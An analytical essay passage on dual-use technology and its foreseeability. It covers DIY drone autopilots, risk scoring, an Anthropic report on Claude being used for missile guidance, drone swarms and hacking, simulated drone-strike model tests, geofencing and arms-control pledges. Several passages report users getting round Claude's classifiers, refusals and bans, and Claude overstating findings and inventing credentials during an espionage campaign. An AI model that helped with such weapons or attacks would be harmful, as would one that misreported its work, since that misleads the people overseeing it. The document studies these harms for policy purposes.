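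Drug researchers have documented their own failure to foresee a harmful use. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues describe how a conference invitation led them to consider how someone might misuse their work. They reversed the aim of an AI model that helped them look for new drugs, so that it sought out harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates. The molecules existed only on a computer, but the result startled the researchers. They had spent decades using computers to improve health and had thought of security as a concern for people who handled germs or poisons, which they concluded had been naive.

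This is good evidence that experts can overlook a danger in their own field, but weaker evidence that they cannot foresee it, since these experts found the danger almost as soon as someone gave them a reason to look.

### What drone hobbyists expected

Armed hobby drones were much easier to imagine. In 2002, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons threats, the group of states that coordinate their controls on missile exports took a first step towards addressing terrorist use of drones. In May 2006, a year before Chris Anderson started DIY Drones, *Terrorists' Unmanned Air Force* (Hambling, 2006) reported an arms control researcher's view of the drone as a kind of "suicide bomber on steroids". Hambling also mentioned a scenario in which attackers launch a mass of drones from a merchant ship in international waters. Operation Spider's Web was similar, but used trucks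 instead of a ship.

Hobbyists raised the possibility of misuse as soon as they saw Anderson's plane. In March 2007 a user called zlite, almost certainly Anderson, announced it on the technology site Slashdot in *World's First Lego Autopilot*. One reader replied that he had misspelled "cruise missile", and another joked about terrorists flying bombs into things. That June, a commenter in MetaFilter's *OMG! DIY UAV* (2007) asked how much explosive would fit inside.

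By August Anderson had a real case to consider. A 17-year-old in Tehran had built a drone in the colours of the Iranian flag and was asking other hobbyists for help. Anderson, if he was zlite, asked Slashdot's readers in *Can Open Source Give Comfort To the Enemy?* whether national security should ever limit an open-source project. One reader doubted that open-source drone software could ever run a weapons platform without significant further work. Another thought home-made drones might fail more often than military ones but that larger numbers could make up for their lack of precision, which fairly describes how Ukraine would use them fifteen years later.

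Anderson seems to have worried more about regulation than about possible harm. The Technology Liberation Front (2007) quotes a post in which he said his instinct was to help anyone who asked, but that hobbyists were "just a pen stroke away from being regulated out of existence". Gawker's *A drone debate leaves Wired's editor unmanned* mocked him for being afraid of how others' fears might affect him.

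In February 2008, a commenter in jmorin007's (2008) thread *Killer robots pose latest militant threat* called the danger "extremely obvious to anyone working on DIY drones" and said that DIY Drones members had discussed it the year before. That October, in a thread started by dbarrym (2008), a former member said he had left the site because any child could now fly a bomb into a school. A month later he wondered if he had been too harsh. Another hobbyist told him that it was too late to start worrying, since anyone who could find the site could also use Google.

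It is not surprising that so many people thought of arming drones, since hobbyists were making a civilian version of something that most people already knew as a weapon. *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization* (2026), from UNICRI, a UN research institute on crime, connects hobbyists' interest in arming drones with a "wider cultural imaginary" shaped by video games and by armies' real use of drones.

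### Which failure was it?

Short's surprise is compatible with all this. His remark, as Hamill quotes it, came straight after his claim about half of Russia's bombers, so the "outcome" that surprised him is most naturally read as the loss of all those aircraft. Someone can know that a drone could carry a bomb and still be surprised by an attack on that scale. The project had also had a pledge against weaponisation for seven years by then, so its developers had clearly imagined that their work could be used in weapons.

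Other hobbyists imagined terrorists using model aircraft but thought it unlikely. In Model Aviation's *Who is the terrorist here?* (2007), Dave Brown, the president of the main American model aircraft association, accepted that someone could do terrible things with a model plane. But he argued that terrorists had easier, cheaper and more effective methods, and pointed out that nobody proposed to ban cars because of car bombs. His judgement was reasonable when a working autopilot was still a project for enthusiasts, but became less so every year as drones got cheaper and easier to fly.

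By his own account, Anderson expected the harm and went ahead. In *When your invention becomes a weapon*, an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?*, he told the host, Caterina Fake, that he felt bad when he read that Islamic State was using drones, some of which he assumed drew on the project's work. But he found it "entirely predictable". He described reading a novel about swarms of killer drones on a flight, then opening his laptop to keep writing a swarming program for his own drones. He saw that a character in the book would have stopped at that point, but he decided to continue.

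Anderson thought it wrong to take a useful technology away from everyone because a tiny minority abused it. He also believed that inventors need not consider every implication of their work, but should tell the authorities what was possible and then accept whatever limits they set. He briefed government agencies and said he had reported suspicious users many times. In its published site rules, DIY Drones banned any discussion of military uses and promised to report members who seemed to intend harm.

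This division of labour works only if officials understand what inventors tell them. Fake objected that they often don't, and Anderson agreed that this was a flaw in his argument. Fake also suggested that inventors should bring the government a list of ways their work could go wrong, but Anderson feared that officials would shut the project down until they had worked out what to do. An inventor who foresees a harm may therefore have a good reason to keep quiet about it.

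He foresaw the kind of misuse but admitted one error, which was underestimating how much it would matter. He had assumed that if most people were good, giving everyone powerful tools would do more good than harm. He came to think that a few bad people with such tools could have far more effect than many good ones.

Collingridge's dilemma still applies when early makers can foresee some harmful uses, because it requires only that they know too little to justify control. In 2007 Anderson knew that someone might arm a home-made drone, but few people would have thought that a good enough reason to stop him and his children from flying a Lego autopilot. By the time there was a good enough reason, the code had already spread widely.

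### The case for the founders

The best defence of the founders is that their critics may be showing hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once you know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended, though not always truthfully. Those people rated the ending they had been given as more likely, based on the evidence, than did people who had been told no ending.

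Predictions of armed drones are easy to find in old forums now that we know what to look for. The same discussions contain many other fears. Slashdot's readers joked about drug smugglers and an uprising of Lego robots, and Hambling's article mentioned chemical, biological and radioactive payloads. A founder who tried to act on every warning would have had to take these seriously too. The early warnings were also mostly about terrorists and hostile governments, so they were a poor guide to what a country under invasion might do.

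Hindsight bias also makes Anderson's confession weaker evidence than it sounds. He said that "we knew this was going to happen all along" after it had happened, and people who know an outcome tend to misremember how strongly they expected it.

But hindsight can't have altered what people wrote in 2006, 2007 and 2008. Those posts show that the use was easy to imagine and that people raised it with Anderson from the start. They don't show that he should have thought it probable, let alone foreseen the scale of the war in Ukraine. The defence is strong against the charge that the founders should have predicted Spider's Web, but weak against the charge that they should have considered weapons at all.

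### Scoring the risk in advance

Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to consider such risks before they publish, using methods already common in other fields. Roboticists would first ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They would then judge how serious the risk is, and finally decide whether to accept it, reduce it, avoid it by not publishing, or pass it on by alerting others, such as a government.

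Makers estimate the likelihood of misuse from how mature the work is, how they will release it, and how much skill and money misuse would take. They estimate severity from who or what the misuse would affect, how far the harm would spread, whether the harm would recur, and how directly the misuse would cause it. They can then score likelihood and severity as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) and multiply the two scores in a grid called a risk matrix.

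The scores below are illustrative, because Righetti and Boulanin compare flight-control software with a surgical robot without giving numbers. The first row is for a crude autopilot like Anderson's first one, which did little more than keep a plane level and turn it towards home.

| Open release | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude hobby autopilot, 2007 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low |
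| Mature flight-control software, today | 3 | 3 | 9 | High |
| Surgical robot | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low |

The surgical robot scores 1 for likelihood because an attacker would need expensive equipment, specialist skill and access to a patient. It scores 2 for severity because it could kill, but only one person at a time. Mature flight software scores 3 for likelihood because armies and armed groups already use it, and 3 for severity because drones can do harm far from where they are launched and an attacker can send hundreds.

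The two rows for autopilots illustrate Collingridge's dilemma. In 2007, when the founders could still have kept the code to themselves, an honest assessment would probably have supported going ahead. The score is high only after the code has spread. Makers would therefore need to repeat the assessment as a project matures, including before each major release.

The scores can also be read in more than one way. If the surgical robot gets 3 for severity, because death is the most severe harm, the product of its scores rises to 3. Righetti and Boulanin's example grid labels that result "medium", but the key beneath it counts 3 as low. The key also puts 6 in both the medium and the high band. A team that wanted to publish could easily settle on the lower rating.

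Multiplying likelihood by severity can give very different risks the same score. A disaster that will probably never happen gets 1 × 3 and a nuisance that happens every week gets 3 × 1, so both score 3, though few people would treat them alike. The numbers only put risks in order. "High" severity is scored three times as high as "low", but it may be a thousand times as bad.

Makers can also score only the uses they have thought of. Urbina and colleagues would have had no misuses to enter in the grid before the conference prompted them to think about the subject, which is one reason for Righetti and Boulanin's advice to involve people with different views. Even a varied group may assess each item separately and miss what someone can do by combining several. Spider's Web used an autopilot, mobile phone networks, wooden cabins and trucks, and someone assessing only the autopilot would have had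 little reason to consider trucks.

The likelihood of a harmful use is hard to score without records of past misuse, and Righetti and Boulanin propose that the profession start collecting them. Severity depends partly on which side the assessor is on. A Ukrainian engineer and a Russian one would probably agree that a drone running ArduPilot can destroy a bomber, but disagree about whether that is a harm.

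A risk matrix also cannot make anyone act on the result. Righetti and Boulanin observe that roboticists currently have no incentive to assess the risks before they put software online. A maker in Anderson's position could fill in the grid correctly, get a 9 and publish anyway, because he either thinks the benefits are greater or expects someone else to publish something similar.

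## AI models used against their makers' rules

ArduPilot's developers could not know who downloaded their program, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Such services are a good test of premise 3, the claim that makers cannot take back or police a tool once it has spread, because if any maker can control how its tool is used, these companies should be able to.

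Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, forbids customers to use them to design weapons, write targeting software or arm drones. A revised policy, in force since 12 November 2026, explicitly covers guidance and control software, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anyone who designs a missile with Claude therefore misuses it in the sense of breaking its maker's rules, whatever the missile is for. As the ban is worded, a Ukrainian engineer who asked for help with an attack drone would break it too.

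### Access and uplift

Uplift is how much more someone who gets round a model's rules can do with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the team that investigates abuse of Claude, considers uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth.

Suppose a fraudster writes to pensioners pretending to be their bank. With an AI model, he might write each letter in a minute instead of an hour, or write to ten thousand people instead of fifty. He might also do something he didn't know how to do before, such as answer a suspicious customer's questions about mortgages. But if he only uses the model to correct the spelling in letters he was going to send anyway, he gains almost nothing from breaking its maker's rules.

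Measuring uplift requires knowing what the fraudster would have done without the model, which nobody can observe. In a real case, an investigator has to estimate it from what the fraudster already knew, how fast he worked and what other help he could have found.

### The cases Anthropic published

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, under seven headings: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). The cases have little in common except that they broke Anthropic's rules. A Chinese app studio advertised that everyone on its dating apps was human, but filled them with more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A consultant in Mali designed a system that monitors about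 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service.

Six cases concern conventional weapons. In four, the users worked on weapons or their software, and in the other two they were buying goods or gathering intelligence.

| Users' location | What they used Claude for | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test launch, which apparently failed |
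| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Plans for a system to intercept torpedoes | A technical proposal of more than 200 pages |
| China | Software for jamming and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | Buying goods with military uses despite European trade controls | Supplier searches, requests for quotes and tender documents |
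| China | Intelligence on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings, including a 23-page report for senior officials |

The cell in northern Yemen had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

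The cell also adapted an open-source autopilot, so it was using the work of two makers. The autopilot's developers probably never knew about this, whereas Anthropic could at least block requests and close accounts. Its safeguards stopped many of the cell's requests but let others through. The cell went on to test-fire a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

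They returned to Claude, which is good evidence that they found it useful, but it doesn't show how useful. Without Claude, they might have got to the same failed launch a year later, or a week later with another model.

In mid-May 2026, the Russian group started a project, which it called DronDoc or Serafim, to build a swarm of first-person-view kamikaze drones that could attack without a pilot. Its design let onboard software select targets, including people, and detonate the explosive without human involvement. The group trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, with targets sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for demonstration strikes. Anthropic found that the group had tested code on real electronics, but doesn't report that any drone flew.

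In this project, Anthropic had lost control over how its model was used, because the model was helping to build a weapon that the company's rules forbid. The group was also planning to give up much of its control over how the drones behaved. If a drone in the finished swarm had mistaken a farmer for an enemy soldier, nobody could have corrected it.

Anthropic believes the group was made up of freelancers with ties to a regional university and was not a state body. The members claimed to have money from the Russian defence ministry and two other state sources, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the group had done only ordinary freelance work. That work still broke a rule, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but checking any one of those eight accounts would have turned up nothing about weapons. The Russian buyer was also hard to spot,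 because each request for a quote or a tender document looked mundane, and his purpose was clear only from the whole set.

### Chosen cases and missing ones

These are the most notable and novel cases Anthropic found, and the company warns that they are not typical. The six weapons cases therefore don't show how common such work is or whether it is increasing. The list of countries is also a poor guide to who does it, because investigators may look harder at users in China or Russia, where any use of the models already breaks a rule.

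Only one instance of the published misuse, among the distillation cases, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Fable has stricter safeguards than the other models, and the general public cannot use the latest Mythos models. These restrictions may have prevented misuse, or the people who got past them may have been better at avoiding detection.

Cases of misuse that are caught reveal little about those that aren't. Anthropic notes, in discussing biology, that users who openly state a malicious aim are often unsophisticated. More careful users might be getting a lot of help, or there might be very few of them. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, urged similar caution in 2024 after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported on influence campaigns that had been weak. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* quotes him as saying that people "should not over-index"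 on that report.

For the biology cases, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of some other cases. Microsoft had described one of the hacking methods in July 2026, for example, and journalists had exposed a surveillance company three years earlier. The accounts of the rocket cell and the drone swarm rest on Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation, and it wants democracies to protect their lead in advanced chips. These are reasons to want an independent review of the cases Anthropic left out, though not to think it invented the ones it reported.

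### Espionage and influence campaigns

Hacking provides clearer evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, because investigators can count targets and break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

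That percentage measures how the group divided its work, not how much more it could do with Claude. A state-sponsored group can usually find human hackers, so it probably gained mostly in speed and in the number of targets it could attack at once. It also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work.

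By the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist had run a campaign against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and had broken into at least 14 of them. Anthropic thinks that such a campaign would previously have needed a team. This is stronger evidence than the spying case that AI makes attackers more capable, because the activist apparently had no team. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic describes, so greater AI autonomy did not always mean greater harm.

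OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 describes a campaign that had a large effect with apparently little help from AI. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, a Russian group ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they worked for. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at five on a six-level scale, higher than any it had previously disrupted.

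Yet these human employees seem to have produced most of the centre's original content, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, according to Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*, a Romanian account of the findings. In one scheme, they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement collaborated with the Nazis. They could probably have done this decades ago with a forged letterhead. The Polish press covered one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring Bandera's supporters from the country.

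An Iranian group that used ChatGPT for published material invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. It also produced batches of political comments for social media, but OpenAI found little sign that many people engaged with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

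Much of what OpenAI knows about the Russian campaign comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, which the operators had reason to exaggerate. CNA notes that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims.

### Tests with simulated drones

Anthropic also ran tests to compare how well different models do the same job, which real cases can't show. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published alongside the threat report, models had to write software to fly a simulated drone into a car. The drone ran Betaflight, the free program that Ukrainian manufacturers adopted from drone racing.

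Each launch began 300 to 450 metres from the car. The test marked the car only in the first camera picture. After a launch, the model received the result and a record of the flight, and could revise its software before trying again. The model had twelve launches per trial and five trials in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in all. The easiest setting had a brightly coloured car parked in an empty field. In harder ones, the car moved, blended into the background or tried to escape.

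| Model | Hits on the parked car | Hits on a car at steady road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

All of these are Anthropic's models except Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3's overall score amounts to about nine hits in 540 launches, nearly all on the parked car. Even Opus 5 did badly in the harder settings, hitting the car on 8% of launches when its colours stood out less. The other models never hit it in that setting. No model reliably coped with camouflage, decoys or a driver taking evasive action.

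Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders at dropping a load on a target. It came within five metres on 83% of flights over a stationary target, while Opus 5 did so on almost all of them. When the target moved at about three metres a second, Kimi K3  's rate was 53% and Opus 5's was 76%. Someone who looked only at the strike rates would underestimate what people can do with a downloaded model.

Anthropic acknowledges that simulation cannot replace tests with real hardware. The simulated camera images were simpler than real ones, which made some parts of the job easier, although drones in actual use can have better cameras. The tests also gave the models a finished drone, whereas a group that wants to build a weapon needs materials and manufacturing equipment.

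Even so, Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. That is a reasonable description of what a person and a model could achieve together in the simulator, but wind, poor light and faulty parts could all make a real drone hit a real car less often.

The tests also don't measure uplift, as Anthropic acknowledges. Measuring it would require comparing engineers who had a model with equally skilled engineers who didn't. A model that hits the car 80% of the time gives a great deal of uplift to a team with no software for the task, but little to a team whose software already performs that well.

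### What the bans achieved

Anthropic says it disrupted the operations in the four cases of weapons development, meaning it banned every account it could link to the people involved. It also shared information with outside partners where it thought this appropriate. ArduPilot's volunteers could do nothing comparable. So if premise 3 means that a maker has no power to police its tool, the premise is false for a hosted model.

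Bans work best when they come early. Anthropic closed one surveillance company's account while the company's system was still at the pilot stage. It also banned a French advertising agency whose network of some 70 fake news sites had published at least 8,913 articles but had not yet built a real audience. But in the 2025 spying case, the group had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

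A company that withdraws a model from its users can't take back what they have already made with it. The Yemen cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. In Mali, the ban stopped the consultant's design work, but the intelligence service runs the finished platform on its own computers with other AI models, and Anthropic accepts that closing the account did not affect the platform. It still produces dossiers on phone numbers without checking for a warrant, because the consultant had removed that check before he lost his account.

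Banned users can also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that gave virologists access to AI models in countries where it does not offer Claude. Some of the virologists' work concerned changes that could make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more harmful. The platform's operator regained access within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

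Influence campaigns can outlast an AI company's ban because their websites and social media accounts belong to other companies or to the campaigners themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced in August that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute's website kept publishing and that the campaign's reach was modest. The ban may have made the work slower or more expensive, but there is no public measure of how much.

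Companies also try to stop misuse before they have identified the user, using classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden subjects and block the exchange. Anthropic has introduced new ones for weapons development and high-yield explosives. Its biological classifiers seem to have limited the harm when a researcher was planning to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. They blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic estimates gave limited and mostly clerical help.

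Classifiers work less well when a request could serve a good or bad purpose. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the biological classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were working on new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked work on painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

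Claude's refusals were also unreliable. It refused to produce a report for a user connected with China's security services, but the user later obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". In other cases, Anthropic found that Claude refused openly malicious requests but helped with much of the software behind them.

A user banned by one company can also still turn to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people running these operations may use several models at different stages. The Chinese researcher who wrote the air defence software already had another model running on an internal network, where Anthropic could not switch it off. How much a ban hinders such a user depends on how much worse the next available model is. In the September 2026 drone tests, someone who had to replace Opus 5 with Kimi K3 would have lost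 nearly all ability to hit a moving car, but much less of the ability to drop a load on a stationary target.

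## Limits that makers build in or write into licences

Anthropic can close the account of someone it catches using its AI to design a missile. Companies that sell drones and volunteers who publish the software that flies them have no account to close, so they have to act earlier, by building limits into the tool, attaching conditions to it or choosing who gets it. If these measures still work once someone else has the tool, premise 3 is too pessimistic.

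### No-fly zones

The best-known built-in limit is geofencing, which DJI, the Chinese maker of the Mavic and Phantom drones, introduced in 2013. Fortune (2015) explains that the drone uses GPS to compare its position with a map of restricted areas, such as the area around an airport. It warns the pilot near a restricted area and will not fly into it. This works only if the drone has an accurate GPS position, a current map and software that its owner hasn't altered.

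DJI seems to have tried geofencing against Islamic State. According to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017), new no-fly zones covering large parts of both countries appeared in DJI's app that February, around the time of an Iraqi offensive in Mosul.

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked DJI to block all its products that buyers had activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DroneXL (2022), a drone news site, published his letter and the reply. DJI offered to geofence the whole of Ukraine if the government formally requested it. Because a geofence restricts drones by location and not by user, DJI warned that it would affect every DJI drone there, including those flown by Ukrainians. An owner who never connected to the internet would not receive the updated flight restrictions.

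Owners can also remove the limits. In 2017 DJI responded to reports of unauthorised changes by updating its firmware, the software stored in the drone, and warned that its warranty would not cover damage caused by such changes. Soldiers whose drones may last only a week have little reason to care about a warranty. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Russian developers claim about 200,000 drones had received their "1001" firmware by March 2025. This firmware removes the manufacturer's flight limits, makes the drone harder to mislead with false GPS signals and lets it use bigger batteries.

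In January 2025 DJI gave up most of its control over where its drones can fly in the United States. Its apps began to show map data from the Federal Aviation Administration, and the old no-fly zones became warning zones, which a pilot can enter after an alert. DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier. It argued that operators are responsible for their flights, and that regulators had not required geofencing in more than a decade, preferring measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifier. The old zones also delayed lawful flights, because even a rescue team with instant official approval had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request.

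These are good reasons, but DJI also maintained that geofencing had always been meant to educate pilots, not to enforce rules. That explanation fits a hobbyist who strays towards an airport, but it doesn't seem to fit the zones in Iraq and Syria. DJI found no evidence of increased risk after the change in Europe, which is some reassurance about careless pilots but very little about attackers, who could already get round the zones.

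### Smaller releases and vetted users

A maker can also limit a release. Righetti and Boulanin list several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The maker can leave out a function or a dangerous detail, release the work in stages, or give it only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Leaving out a function works best when the function is hard to build. DJI refuses to customise its drones for military use, but a soldier can use a few cheap parts to build a device that drops grenades. Users of open code can write the missing function themselves. Withholding details from a paper can be more effective, because readers may need specialist knowledge to work them out. Urbina and his colleagues withheld details when they described their search for harmful molecules.

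Staged release gives the maker time to watch for misuse and add safeguards before the next stage. Righetti and Boulanin cite OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as examples. The method works only if misuse appears during the trial period and the maker is willing to stop if it does. Hobbyists flew ArduPilot for years before it became known as a weapon, so a six-month pause would probably have revealed no misuse.

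Many companies that make DNA to order already check their customers' identities. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that the owners of risky robotics code could do the same, by asking people to prove their identity through a trusted source and say what they want the code for. Applicants can lie, though, and even honest ones can pass the files on. Such checks are more useful for products that customers must reorder, such as DNA, than for files that anyone can copy after one download.

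### Licences and codes of conduct

ArduPilot's pledge against weaponisation is not part of its licence. The project releases its code under GPLv3, a standard free-software licence that lets anyone run the program for any purpose. People who pass on the program must include its source code and pass on the same freedoms. Under the separate code of conduct, developers must also try to find out what a piece of work is for if they have reason to think the vehicle may become a weapon. The weapons rule applies even when developers are not representing the project, and the penalty is a ban from contributing.

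ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI programs that help write its code, instructing them never to generate code that supports weaponisation. The instruction is in a file kept with the code, so an AI program working on a weapons maker's private copy will receive the instruction only if the weapons maker leaves the file there.

Righetti and Boulanin suggest going further and writing forbidden uses into open-source licences. This would give a maker grounds to revoke offenders' access, refuse them updates, sue them or blacklist them. The terms could also apply in every country at once, though Righetti and Boulanin concede that such terms might be too weak a legal basis for holding anyone to account.

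Many programmers object that a licence restricting how software is used is not open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition, rules out licences that forbid use in a particular field. Such restrictions also create practical problems. A drone company may combine code from fifty projects, and if one bans weapons, another bans police work and a third bans crop spraying, the company has to check every customer against all their rules. Someone would also have to decide whether a drone that finds wounded soldiers counts as a weapon if it also finds the enemy.

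Supporters of restrictions can reply that authors shouldn't have to give their work to people who will kill with it, and that established companies obey licences because they have lawyers and could lose money. A ban might therefore deter a large arms manufacturer but not a militia, and it wouldn't necessarily deter an army. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, and the Chinese military reportedly used the model anyway.

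ArduPilot's developers would find it hard to change its licence now. Contributors generally keep the copyright in what they wrote, so a change would need agreement from a great many people, and the copies already in circulation would keep their old terms. A ban would have forbidden Ukraine's use of the software as well as Russia's.

### Refusing to sell

DJI took this even-handed approach in April 2022. On 21 April it restated its policy of not selling drones for military use, adapting them for it or servicing those it knows an army is using. Dealers had to agree not to sell to customers who clearly planned such a use, or DJI would stop doing business with them. Five days later DJI temporarily suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) quotes a company statement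 that also presented the suspension as a matter of principle and said DJI abhorred any harmful use of its drones.

The drones kept arriving. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister said that the country was buying up to 60% of the world's production of Mavics, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. That may be an exaggeration, but a government struggling to find Mavics would probably not have claimed it. Russia also bought drones through other countries. It imported $125 million worth from Thailand between January and November 2025, most of them made in China, according to Khomenko, who cites a Bloomberg investigation. The figure covers all brands, so DJI's share is unclear.

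A dealer in a third country can resell a drone to anyone, and it will fly without further help from its manufacturer. In November 2022, while objecting to the Pentagon's description of it as a Chinese military company, DJI wrote that "we cannot influence how our drones are being used once they leave our control". This is close to premise 3, though DJI had an interest in making it sound as if nothing more could be done.

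### Withdrawing a service

SpaceX had more power over Starlink, its satellite internet service, because Starlink terminals don't work without the company's satellites. SpaceX never officially sold terminals in Russia, but they reached Russian troops in occupied Ukraine through third countries, registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington. At the end of 2025, Russian forces were mounting them on drones that could strike up to 80 km behind the front.

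In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved Starlink terminals and cut off the rest. SpaceX also made terminals disconnect above roughly 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the Russian strike drones that carried them. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* reports that both sides said the list began to hurt Russia's war effort almost at once. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to attack Ukrainian supply lines.

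These are early assessments, and The War Zone notes that there are ways round the speed limit and that the limit can also hamper Ukraine's drones. But the case shows that a maker can sometimes limit hardware already in an enemy's hands. SpaceX didn't need to recover the terminals or persuade anyone to install an update. It could tell friend from enemy because Ukraine supplied the list, information DJI said it lacked in 2022.

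### The robot-makers' pledge

In October 2022 six organisations promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) lists them as Open Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree. In the letter, which Boston Dynamics published as *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement.

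Military Times (2022) cited the words "when possible" in the pledge as a reason for scepticism. A video from that July had shown a gun firing from the back of a four-legged Unitree robot, reportedly armed by a Russian hoverbike maker. Ghost Robotics, an American company that had not signed the pledge, had displayed a robot dog with a rifle in 2021, so a buyer who wanted an armed robot could go to a company the pledge did not cover.

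Unitree's robots have since appeared repeatedly with Chinese soldiers. The Standard's *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters investigation from August 2026, describes state television footage of Unitree's Go2 robots alongside troops and of a modified B1 firing an assault rifle. In *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that an armed version of another Unitree model had appeared in joint drills in Mongolia a few weeks earlier. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies.

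None of this proves that Unitree broke its promise. The company says its robots are for civilian use and that it doesn't sell to the Chinese military, and Kharon, a research firm that investigates companies' ties, could not establish how the army got the robots. But Kharon found that at least eight of the universities Unitree supplied held licences for secret defence work, and one stated in its purchasing documents that its robot was for "weapon science and technology". If Unitree saw those documents, even a brief review of the customer's plans should have raised a question. Reviewing Chinese customers would not, however, have stopped the US Marines from fitting a rocket launcher to a Unitree robot, as they did in a test in November 2023.

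The pledge had more effect at Boston Dynamics. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the company had abandoned a sale of its robot dog, Spot, to a police supplier that would have equipped it with stun grenades. According to a former employee, the company's ethics committee had at first approved the deal, partly because a robot might make dangerous situations safer for officers. Staff feared that police would use it against protesters. The company said the contract barred this and limited the robot to cases such as armed suspects and hostage-taking, but it dropped the deal because the sale risked undermining the pledge.

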